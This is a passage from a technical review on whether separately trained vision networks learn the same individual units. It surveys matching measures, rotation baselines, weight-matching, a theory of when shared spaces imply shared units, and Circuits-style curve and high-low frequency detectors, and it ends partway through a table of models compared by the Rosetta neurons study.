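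Wang and colleagues left open whether their low scores mean that the networks learn different things or that subspace matching is a poor measure. The deletion procedure gives some reason to suspect the measure. Suppose network A has independent units a and b, and network B has

c = (a + b)/√2 and e = (a − b + r)/√3

where r is independent of a and b, and a, b and r all have mean 0 and variance 1. With ε = 0.5, three of the four units pass at first. The relative distance is 0.41 for a and b and zero for c. Only e fails, at 0.58. But once e is gone, a and b have only c to match, which raises their distance to 0.71, so they fail as well. Then c has no partners left. The similarity is zero, even though linear regression from each network to the other would explain 83% of the variance on average.

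### Measures that ignore rotation

Many comparisons of networks use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA). CCA finds weighted sums of units in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other. CKA compares which inputs produce similar activity in each network. As Khosla and Williams point out, rotating the units of one network affects neither measure, so both would give a perfect score to two networks whose units differ only by a rotation. A high score therefore can't show that single units recur.

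Two networks could contain the same kinds of units and still have a low CKA score. *Contravariance Theory* notes that CKA changes when a network duplicates some units or scales them unequally. *Dogs aren’t Cars* adds that when the images span many categories, CKA mostly reflects agreement about the categories rather than about individual images.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brains. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) objects that the usual methods leave out what individual neurons respond to. An earlier preprint with the same title reported shared axes in biological systems and in the second-to-last layer of trained networks, according to *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*.

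### Soft matching

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width, and the result of semi-matching depends on which network one starts from. Khosla and Williams developed soft matching to avoid both problems. It treats the comparison as a transport problem, in which the units in network A hold equal shares of a total weight and the units in network B must each receive an equal share of it. Any unit may split its weight among several units in the other network. Units that respond more alike count as closer together, and the method finds the plan that moves the weight the shortest total distance. The amount moved between two units is the strength of their match.

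If P_ij is the amount shipped from unit i to unit j, the soft matching score is

s = max Σ P_ij ρ(i, j)

where ρ is the correlation between the two units. The amounts can't be negative, each of the N units in A ships 1/N in total, and each of the M units in B receives 1/M. Suppose A has two units, B has three, and the correlations are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
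| **A2** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each unit in A has weight 1/2, and each unit in B has weight 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from A1 to B1, 1/3 from A2 to B3, and the remaining 1/6 from each A unit to B2. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.8/3 = 0.75, whichever network you start from. Semi-matching would give 0.85 starting from A and 0.77 starting from B.

When the layers have equal widths, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. Soft matching also corrects the bias towards wide layers. In the earlier case of two unrelated three-unit networks and a six-unit network, it gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one instead of 1.

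### Rotating the units

Even random axes in two similar spaces will correlate to some degree, so a good matching score does not by itself show that the units are special. Khosla and Williams therefore measured how the score changes as they rotate one network's activations by fractional powers, Q^α, of a random rotation Q. The units are unchanged at α = 0, and their axes are completely random at α = 1. The score should fall steadily as α increases if networks converge on similar units, but should not change if the axes learned in training are arbitrary.

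The score did fall, in both early and late convolutional layers, when Khosla and Williams compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, and when they compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They conclude that the networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes.

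Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla ran a larger comparison in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025). They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks from different seeds on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each layer, they looked for the matrix M that minimises ‖Y − MX‖², where X and Y are the activations of the two networks. They did this for three types of matrix: a permutation, which only reorders the units; an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate and reflect the activations (the Procrustes problem); and any matrix (linear regression).

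Permutations are a special case of orthogonal matrices, which are a special case of linear maps, so each looser rule can fit the training data at least as well as the stricter one. The score is the correlation between MX and Y, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation. If a rotation scores much higher than a permutation, the networks share structure that doesn't line up with single units. If a linear map scores much higher than a rotation, one network's representation is also a stretched or skewed version of the other's.

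Linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations, and permutations scored lower than both. All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Kapoor and colleagues report that alignment in the deeper layers stays above 0.5, but this can only be true of linear maps and rotations, because the lowest permutation score in each network lies between 0.20 and 0.29. They also compared every layer with every layer of the other architectures. Layers at similar depths matched best, even under soft matching, so Li and colleagues probably missed few matches by comparing only corresponding layers.

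They then applied a random rotation to one network and repeated the permutation matching. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among each network's layers before and after rotation. The last column gives the smallest and largest drops in score among those layers.

| Network | Dataset | Original units | After rotation | Advantage of original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.247–0.752 | 0.215–0.689 | 6% to 51% |
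| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.254–0.828 | 0.242–0.828 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.277–0.769 | 0.239–0.661 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.273–0.758 | 0.231–0.684 | 2% to 35% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 | 42% to 90% |

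Kapoor and colleagues describe these percentages as drops in alignment, but a positive score can't drop by 202% and stay positive. The figures make sense if they are relative to the rotated score. On that reading, the original units in ResNet18's most sensitive layer scored about three times as high as the rotated ones, so rotation lowered the score by about 67%.

The original units score higher than the rotated ones in almost every layer, and the gap tends to be larger on ImageNet. But the rotated scores are also high. ResNet50's best score on CIFAR-100 is 0.828 with or without rotation. A likely reason is that a few strong patterns dominate the activity of some layers, so any random mixture of units picks them up. The AlexNet study had no rotated baseline for its cut-off of 0.5.

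The effect does not require class labels. Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with momentum contrast, a method that uses no labels, and rotation still reduced the average matching score by 15%.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gave a different result. Kapoor and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models from different seeds and found that rotation made no significant difference in any layer. They suspect the activation function is the reason. ReLU outputs are never negative, and permutations are the only rotations or reflections that keep every non-negative vector non-negative. But transformers use GELU, which allows negative outputs, and some of their layers end without a nonlinearity.

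The ReLU argument is incomplete. Real activations do not include every non-negative vector, and if they fill only part of that region, some other rotations would also keep them non-negative. Even if ReLU prevents a network from rotating its units freely, this does not explain why two networks would settle on the same units.

### Training time and unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of networks after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) to see when they become similar. Most of the eventual alignment appeared in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. Similarity between the earliest layers hardly changed, and in some cases fell slightly, because even untrained early layers compute nearly linear functions of the image and so align well from the start. They found the same pattern when they compared each checkpoint with a fully trained network.

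They conclude that the images and the architecture drive the alignment more than the final solution to the task does. But they measured alignment with rotations allowed, so the result is about shared geometry and doesn't show when individual units start to match. In language models, shared geometry and matching units may emerge at different times. Kapoor and colleagues found that alignment up to rotation peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens in the openly released Pythia-160m. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that, in Pythia models of five sizes, most of the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones appeared after about 60 billion tokens.

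Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colours and noise. Early layers remained about as similar across networks as on ordinary photographs, but later layers diverged. In the later layers, alignment was higher for the kinds of images that the networks still classified well, and this relationship became stronger with depth. The comparison again allowed rotations, and a unit-by-unit version could help distinguish units that merely correlate on photographs, such as the detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies.

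### Matching units by their weights

One can also match units by comparing their weights instead of their activations. Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published in 2023, looks for an ordering of one network's units that makes its weights resemble the other's. Reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's incoming weights, so the method can't match each layer independently.

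The usual test of the result is to mix the two networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of all their weights, one evaluates the networks along the line

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two. If the units correspond, the averages should still form a working network, whereas averaging unrelated units should ruin it. The extra error along the line is called the barrier.

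According to Brown and colleagues, Git Re-Basin and a related study found that for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell below 2% of error once the networks were wide enough. On ImageNet, it also shrank with width but remained large.

Brown and colleagues tested whether wide networks learn the same units in a different order, as the CIFAR-10 result seems to suggest. They used ResNet20 networks of increasing width, up to 32 times the standard width. The barrier to averaging two networks fell with width, as expected, but the average correlation between matched units hardly changed.

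Two further experiments by Brown and colleagues explain how this is possible. They first averaged pairs of networks without reordering their units. Once they had recomputed the statistics that the networks use to normalise activations, the barrier still fell with width. They then averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size, which also did less damage in wider networks. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights, and a second network can act partly as noise, so a low barrier is weak evidence for recurring units. Narrower networks may be sensitive to even small mismatches, which makes a high barrier on ImageNet equally weak evidence against them.

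Brown and colleagues also tried to make units match more closely across networks. They copied the first blocks of one trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Copying just two blocks raised the matched correlation considerably, both in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional architecture, and in vision transformers. Deeper layers may therefore differ between seeds partly because they build on different early units. However, Brown and colleagues say they average matched correlations over all layers. If that average includes the copied layers, which are identical in both networks, some of the increase is automatic.

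### Why the results disagree

These studies did not measure the same thing, and they compared their scores with different baselines.

| Study | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Share of units that each network can reproduce from the other within a tolerance | None | Almost zero in most layers of deep networks |
| Khosla and Williams | Average correlation under soft matching | Rotated units | Original units match better |
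| Kapoor and colleagues | Average correlation under one-to-one matching | Rotated units | Original units match better in convolutional networks, but not in vision transformers |
| Brown and colleagues | Average correlation under one-to-one matching | Untrained networks | Trained networks match less well, except the narrowest |

Wang and colleagues' low scores are compatible with the linear alignment that Kapoor and colleagues found, because the first study used a cut-off and the second an average. Suppose a linear map predicts every unit in a layer with a correlation of 0.6. Kapoor and colleagues would report an alignment of 0.6, which is fairly high for a deep layer. The prediction explains 36% of each unit's variance, which corresponds to a relative distance of 0.8 if the activations have mean zero. With a tolerance of 0.5, a unit needs a correlation of at least 0.87 to pass, so every unit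 would fail and the subspace similarity would be zero. The same arithmetic explains why Wang and colleagues found few small matches near the input, even though most units in AlexNet's first layer had a partner with a correlation above 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also measured activations after ReLU. *Contravariance Theory* reproduces a result by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds and found that linear agreement was high just before each nonlinearity and much lower just after it. Wang and colleagues might therefore have found higher scores if they had tested the same layers before ReLU.

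Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the rotation tests because they used a different baseline. If almost every unit in an untrained layer followed the overall brightness of the image, matched units might correlate at 0.9, and rotated units would do just as well. If training then made the units more varied, the matched correlation could fall to 0.5 and the rotated one to 0.3. Brown and colleagues would see a decrease from 0.9 to 0.5, while Kapoor and colleagues would see a new advantage of 0.2. These numbers are invented, but *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* found that units in untrained Pythia models have almost no advantage over rotated ones. Rotation is the better baseline for testing whether training produces recurring units because it keeps the space the same and changes only the axes.

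So the results for convolutional networks are compatible. Single units recur more often than expected by chance, but most are imperfect copies, and a rotation aligns two networks better than any reordering of their units.

### When shared spaces should imply shared units

In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi try to prove when networks that share spaces must also share units. The name comes from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations, measured before the nonlinearity, into the other's. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match except for order and scale.

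Their main argument is that a nonlinearity leaves traces that a linear map can't remove. In the earlier example with units a, b, c and d, ReLU(a) bends where a = 0, while ReLU(c) and ReLU(d) bend where a = −b and a = b, so no weighted sum of ReLU(c) and ReLU(d) bends where ReLU(a) does. The two networks therefore agree perfectly before ReLU but disagree after it. If two networks also agree in the next layer, and that layer depends on the bends, their units must already have had the same axes.

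This applies only to units whose nonlinearity matters. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit used if its input is negative for some of the data and positive for the rest, and if its output has a non-zero weight in the next layer. Let m be the fewest used units a layer needs for a network of the given design to solve the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the layer's width. If two networks are weakly aligned in two adjacent layers, then by the theorem at least m/d of the first layer's units match exactly. For a layer with 256 units and a task that needs 200 of them, that is 78%.

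Real networks are only approximately aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi prove a second version in which the guaranteed share shrinks with the square of the alignment errors. This version contains a constant they have not calculated for any real architecture. They also don't know m for real tasks. They argue that m is probably a sizeable fraction of the width, since larger models keep improving and so seem to use their extra capacity, but they say experiments such as pruning would have to confirm this.

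A further theorem drops the assumption that the intermediate layers are already weakly aligned. It requires that the final layers agree linearly and that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates what others do. Under these conditions, the units must match in every earlier layer, except for certain weights that have zero probability under a random draw. Training does not draw weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it could in principle favour these exceptions.

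When the final agreement is imperfect, the error can grow at each step backwards. The guaranteed share of units that match with accuracy θ is

1 − e² L² / ((1 − θ)² d)

where e is the error in the final layer and L is the product of the factors by which each layer can magnify it. Suppose e is 0.1, five layers each double the error, θ is 0.9 and d is 384. L is then 32 and the formula gives about −1.7, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem is informative only if the networks agree very closely or the layers magnify errors very little.

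The theory predicts that single units recur most when the task is hard relative to the network's width. Brown and colleagues found that width does not improve matching, which is consistent with this prediction because widening a layer without making the task harder lowers m/d. Rotation also has a larger effect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, which fits the prediction if ImageNet is the harder task. Neither experiment was designed to test the theory, and Yamins and Nayebi leave such tests to future work.

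Kapoor and colleagues' results over training are harder to reconcile with contravariance. If networks become similar because the task has few good solutions, they should become similar as they approach one, yet most of the alignment appeared in the first epoch. Kapoor and colleagues present this as evidence against contravariance, but add that their measures could miss later changes. Those measures allowed rotations, so single units could still have come to match later, as they did in Pythia.

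Yamins and Nayebi also disagree with Kapoor and colleagues about vision transformers. Kapoor and colleagues compared the vector for the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. That vector is part of the residual stream, which has no built-in axes. The theory predicts shared axes inside the MLP layers but not in the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi prove this for ReLU and its smooth variant softplus, and expect it to hold for GELU. A rotation test on the MLP neurons of vision transformers could show whether GELU prevents units from recurring or whether Kapoor and colleagues looked in the wrong part of the network.

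## Edge, curve and frequency detectors found in several architectures, 2020 to 2024

The matching studies measured how similarly units respond, but did not establish what the units detect. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI began publishing studies of units in the image classifier InceptionV1. They worked out what makes each unit they studied respond, then looked for units of the same kind in other networks. Their best examples of recurring units are detectors for curves and for transitions between fine and coarse texture. Both kinds lie a few layers above the first layer's edge filters, which researchers already expected to find in any image model.

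### Edge filters in the first layer

Many first-layer units resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the borders. If the stripes are vertical, the weight at horizontal position x and vertical position y is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + γ²y²) / 2s²) · cos(2πx/ℓ + c)

The exponential keeps the filter local, with s setting its size and γ its proportions. The cosine produces the stripes, with ℓ setting their width and c their position. Rotating the pattern gives the other orientations. The filter responds strongly to an edge or line with the right orientation, width and position, and barely responds to an area of uniform brightness.

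Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors made up most of the first layer in every image model the OpenAI group examined. The Gabor filters almost always came in pairs with opposite weights. One reason is that a ReLU unit that responds to light on the left and dark on the right outputs zero for the reverse, so a second unit has to detect that case. InceptionV1's filters are messier than those of other models. The group suspected that little of the training signal had reached its early layers, because the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

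Gabor-like filters also appear without a classifier or any labels. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described small image patches as weighted sums of patterns φᵢ:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)

The patterns are the same for all patches, while the coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. For each patch, the algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise

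Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the same objective, averaged over many patches. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the patch, and the second penalises codes that spread their activity over many coefficients. With S(a) = |a|, for example, the second penalty is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 1.42 for (0.71, 0.71), although both pairs have about the same sum of squares.

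Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns, starting from random values, on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were local and oriented, and each was selective for a certain scale. They looked much like Gabor filters and the patterns that drive simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

When Olshausen and Field gave the algorithm artificial images made of a few randomly activated pixels, it learned single pixels instead of edge filters. Principal components analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns with the most variance and has no sparseness term, did not produce edge filters even from natural images. Its patterns covered the whole patch, and they were practically the same for noise that had the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs but no edges. So edge filters seem to require both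 images with edges and some pressure to describe each image with few active units.

Finding edge filters in the first layers of two classifiers is therefore little evidence that networks converge more generally. The sparse-coding result explains why a network should have a family of filters at many positions, orientations and scales, but it doesn't predict that two training runs will learn the same individual filters.

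### The curve family in InceptionV1

The online journal Distill published the OpenAI group's articles as a series named Circuits and described them as early-stage exploratory research. The team chose InceptionV1 because its roughly 10,000 units seemed few enough for people to go through. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

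The team sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, or sets of units that detect variants of the same thing, but cautioned that some were only categories of convenience. They most closely studied a family of ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. According to Olah and colleagues, these units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

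Feature visualisation provides one piece of evidence. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's activation. For the curve units it always produced a picture of a curve, even when the team rewarded it for producing different kinds of pictures. Everything in the final image is there because it increased the activation, so the result shows that curves cause the units to respond. A unit that detected something merely correlated with curves, such as clock faces, would have produced a different image.

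Feature visualisation finds only the most extreme stimulus, so the team also studied how one of the ten units responded to ordinary photographs. It was active in about 11% of cases. The team sampled images evenly across the unit's range of activations, and one researcher sorted more than 800 of them into four groups without seeing the activations. The groups were curves in the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees. They separated cleanly by activation. Curves in the preferred orientation produced the strongest activations, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees produced the most negative values before ReLU.

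The result is less clear because strong activations are rare. The unit is inactive or barely active most of the time, and the team found that most of the images labelled as curves also fell in that range. They attributed this partly to labelling errors. To give strong activations more weight, they multiplied each activation level by its frequency, which gives its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% by that measure. Many of the remaining images seemed to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed, and he reported seeing afterimages after labelling hundreds of images. A second labeller with no stake in the result would have made the figure more convincing.

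For a more controlled test, the team varied the orientation and radius of curves in simple line drawings and recorded each unit's response. The most effective drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the response grew steadily as the team rounded an angle into an arc. But tiny changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation greatly, so the detectors are not very robust.

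To check that the ten units formed a family, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. As that unit's activation fell, the unit with the next orientation became more active. Together, the ten units covered nearly the full range of orientations.

The weights provide separate evidence. Each curve detector in mixed3b receives input from smaller curve detectors in the layer before. When two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights between them lie along a curve, so the later unit responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Smaller detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. In the next layer, the units that would most be expected to use curve detectors, such as those for circles and spirals, receive strong connections from them.

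In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this explanation by building curve detectors by hand. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. The artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. So the algorithm the team read from the weights is enough to produce the behaviour. The trained units may do more, because the trained network also has many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand. Olah and colleagues concluded that anything else activating the curve detectors must be rare or have a weak effect.

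### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The last, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." As evidence, they showed pictures of curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They added that a couple of low-level features seemed to form in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 (a collection of scene photographs), and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

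They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not yet invested enough in comparing models. That description is fair, because the pictures show selected units with no indication of how many the team looked through to find them. A layer often has hundreds of units, so someone searching it for a curve detector, for example, may well find a passable one. The team also did not repeat the hand-labelling or weight analysis for the curve detectors in the other three networks, so we know much less about those units, although they look like the ones in InceptionV1.

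Curve detectors in InceptionV1 also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team found the same quirk in curve detectors from many other models, including some trained on Places365. This makes the resemblance more persuasive, because nobody looking for a curve detector would think to require the quirk. The team did not know why it happens. It could reflect spoked wheels and clock faces with markings, or be a side effect of the easiest way to build a curve detector from edges. Either explanation would apply to many networks trained on photographs.

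Olah and colleagues considered the earlier matching results suggestive but not conclusive, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector could correlate highly and still be different features. They proposed a stricter standard, in which researchers would first work out what several features are, then show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. To show that circuits also recur, researchers would find corresponding features in successive layers of each model and check that the same pattern of weights connects them.

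The team planned to compare curve detectors across models. Distill's index of the series lists the article on curve detectors as the first of three, and the team had divided the material into how the units behave, how the network builds them, and how they compare across models. The first two parts appeared in 2020 and 2021. The third was not among the nine articles in the index as of March 2026. Other researchers have since searched many networks automatically for common units, but those searches do not examine single features in the same detail.

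### High-low frequency detectors

The series came closest to meeting its own standard with a less familiar feature. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, that respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other only coarse or smooth patterns. A typical example is a sharply focused microphone grille in front of a blurred background. The units also respond to the text of a watermark, where no object ends, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

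As with curves, the team used feature visualisation, photographs and drawn patterns. In the drawings they varied the orientation of the border and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. Later layers use these units mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units in mixed3b most strongly connected to the family, eight help detect boundaries.

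Schubert and colleagues found units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 similar to those in InceptionV1. These were individual units, not weighted sums of units constructed to match. Each network had a family that covered all orientations, although the preferred orientations differed slightly. In all four networks, the detectors appeared between 29 and 33% of the way through the layers. This range is less precise than it looks because AlexNet has so few layers that moving by one changes the depth by more than ten percentage points.

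Comparing the weights is more important, because a unit that detects fine detail on the left and coarse patterns on the right can be built in at least two ways. It could take input from earlier units that already respond to a change of texture in that direction, or from units that detect fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, weighted with opposite signs on the two sides. Both designs could produce the same responses, so neither activations nor pictures of the finished units would reliably distinguish them.

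In InceptionV1, the second design accounts for most of the strong weights. To show this, Schubert and colleagues used a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. Let W(u, p, c) be the weight that detector u gives to channel c of an earlier layer at position p. The approximation is

W(u, p, c) ≈ H(u, p) h(c) + L(u, p) l(c)

The lists h and l specify how much each earlier channel belongs to each of two groups, and cannot contain negative numbers. H and L specify where each detector wants or rejects each group, and can have either sign. For example, take a single detector with three positions and four earlier channels, of which two detect fine texture and two detect coarse texture:

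| | Fine 1 | Fine 2 | Coarse 1 | Coarse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right** | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Here h = (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) and l = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.3) reproduce the table exactly, with H = (1, 0, −1) and L = (−1, 0, 1).

The real weights gave a similar result. One group of channels responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and orientation had little effect on either. Their spatial patterns were nearly mirror images. The team then applied the same method to the high-low frequency detectors of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and found one clear group of each kind in every network.

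The team extracted only the two strongest groups, so the fact that there are two is not a finding. The mirror symmetry also follows automatically whenever a detector uses all its input channels with the same spatial pattern, apart from sign and strength, as in the table. A simple edge detector that compares light with dark would also give two mirror-image groups. The result is specific because the groups respond to fine and coarse texture in all four networks. But for the other three networks, the team identified the groups from feature visualisations and did not report frequency measurements like those they had made in InceptionV1. Nor did they report how much of the weights the two groups leave out.

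Even so, this is stronger evidence than resemblance alone. The detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies could have very different inputs, since a network could build the first from textures and the second from legs and heads. Two high-low frequency detectors that also combine the same kinds of input in the same arrangement are much less likely to be different features that happen to look alike. The architecture is also unlikely to explain the simple structure. InceptionV1 has a narrow bottleneck just before these units that could have encouraged it, but the pattern also appeared in networks without that bottleneck.

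The table lists the networks from both articles. "Mentioned" means that Olah and colleagues said low-level features recur in the network or dataset but did not show its curve detectors.

| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | Same two groups in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Shown | Shown, at 33% of depth | Yes |
| AlexNet | Shown | Shown, at 29% | Yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | Shown | Shown, at 29% | Yes |
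| VGG19 | Shown | Shown | Not reported |
| InceptionV3 | Mentioned | Analysed through weights | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Not reported | Shown, at 33% | Not reported |
| Networks trained on Places | Mentioned | Three candidate units in AlexNet | Not reported |

Nearly all these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the table is better evidence about the effect of architecture than about the effect of data. Photographs have a shallow depth of field, and any network trained on them could benefit from detecting where sharp detail changes to blur. Schubert and colleagues accept that someone could construct a dataset on which these detectors would not form.

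Olah and colleagues said they would regard it as "extremely strong evidence" for universality if neuroscientists discovered a previously unknown feature in animals after it had been found in an artificial network. Some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They used predictive models of recorded neurons to generate varied images that should activate each neuron, then checked the predictions in living animals. Some neurons preferred a fine texture in one part of their field and a coarse pattern in the other. The fine texture could shift without losing its effect, but the coarse pattern had to stay fixed. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the low-frequency group responds to coarse texture in general. The mouse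 neurons therefore closely resemble the artificial units but may not be the same feature.

### Gaps in the curve family

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 do not cover all orientations evenly. The Circuits team plotted the detectors' responses around a circle and found two large gaps near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" units, each of which responds to curves in two quite different orientations.

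Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction across many units, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature for the given input. An L1 penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. The equation has the same form as the one Olshausen and Field used for image patches, with activations in place of pixels. Gorton traces the method to *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), their follow-up on codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to find features in language models.

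For mixed3b, Gorton trained the autoencoder only on the branch that contains most of the curve detectors, and allowed eight times as many features as units. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring positions with strong activity, and then tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that the Circuits team had used. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations between those of the known units, for which no single unit existed.

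One double curve unit split mainly into three features. Two each detected a single curve, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This suggests that the unit stores two curve features in superposition, though a stronger penalty may simply favour narrower features. Another unit, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a detector for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

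Gorton calls the paper a "very early report". It relies on selected examples and doesn't measure how often units split in this way. It also covers only InceptionV1, so we don't know whether curve detectors for the same orientations are also hidden in other networks. But the features in the gaps are a concrete example of what a search for matching units can miss because of superposition.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that even Gorton's features divide up something continuous. The paper replaces single directions with blocks, groups of directions that become active together, and finds that one block can represent curves of every orientation θ. The block's three strongest components account for 89% of its variance. One part of the code varies like cos θ and sin θ, so it repeats only after a full turn. Another varies like cos 2θ and sin 2θ, so it has the same value when a curve is turned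 by 180 degrees. This fits the Circuits team's earlier finding that curve detectors in the layers before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees.

If orientation is continuous, it makes little difference exactly which orientations a network's detectors prefer. Two networks could then contain the same family of detectors with few close matches between individual units. If each network has ten detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, and one family is offset from the other by 18 degrees, each unit lies midway between the two nearest units in the other network. If a unit's response falls off around its preferred orientation as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, its correlation with either of those two units is 0.77 over curves of all orientations. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the correlation is only 0.38, so no curve detector in either network would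 have a counterpart by the 0.5 cut-off used for AlexNet. A linear map can combine neighbouring detectors, which may partly explain why linear maps aligned networks better than permutations did.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also reports curve detectors among the second-layer features of a vision transformer, each tuned to a particular angle and together covering the range of orientations. These features are extracted from the layer's activity and are not single units, so they could recur across seeds even in models whose individual coordinates do not, such as the vision transformers that Kapoor and colleagues compared.

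## Searches for common units across many vision models, 2023 to 2026

The Circuits team identified units by hand, which limited them to a few kinds of unit in a handful of networks. Automated searches cover far more units and networks. A program compares every unit in one network with every unit in another and keeps the best matches, and people look at what those units detect only afterward. Because such a search always returns some matches, its results mean little without an estimate of how many would occur by chance.

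Earlier tools for automatically labelling units worked on one network at a time. Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) correlates a unit's activations with objects outlined in the images, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already listed. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) instead correlated units across different networks, without a list of concepts.

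### Matching units through an image generator

The 2023 team defined Rosetta neurons as units in different models whose activations correlate positively over many inputs. They chose eight models that differ in architecture and training:

| Model | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | ImageNet photographs with class labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Convolutional | ImageNet without labels |
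| CLIP-ResNet50 | Convolutional | Web images with captions |
| DINO-ViT | Transformer | ImageNet without labels |
| MAE | Transformer | ImageNet without labels |
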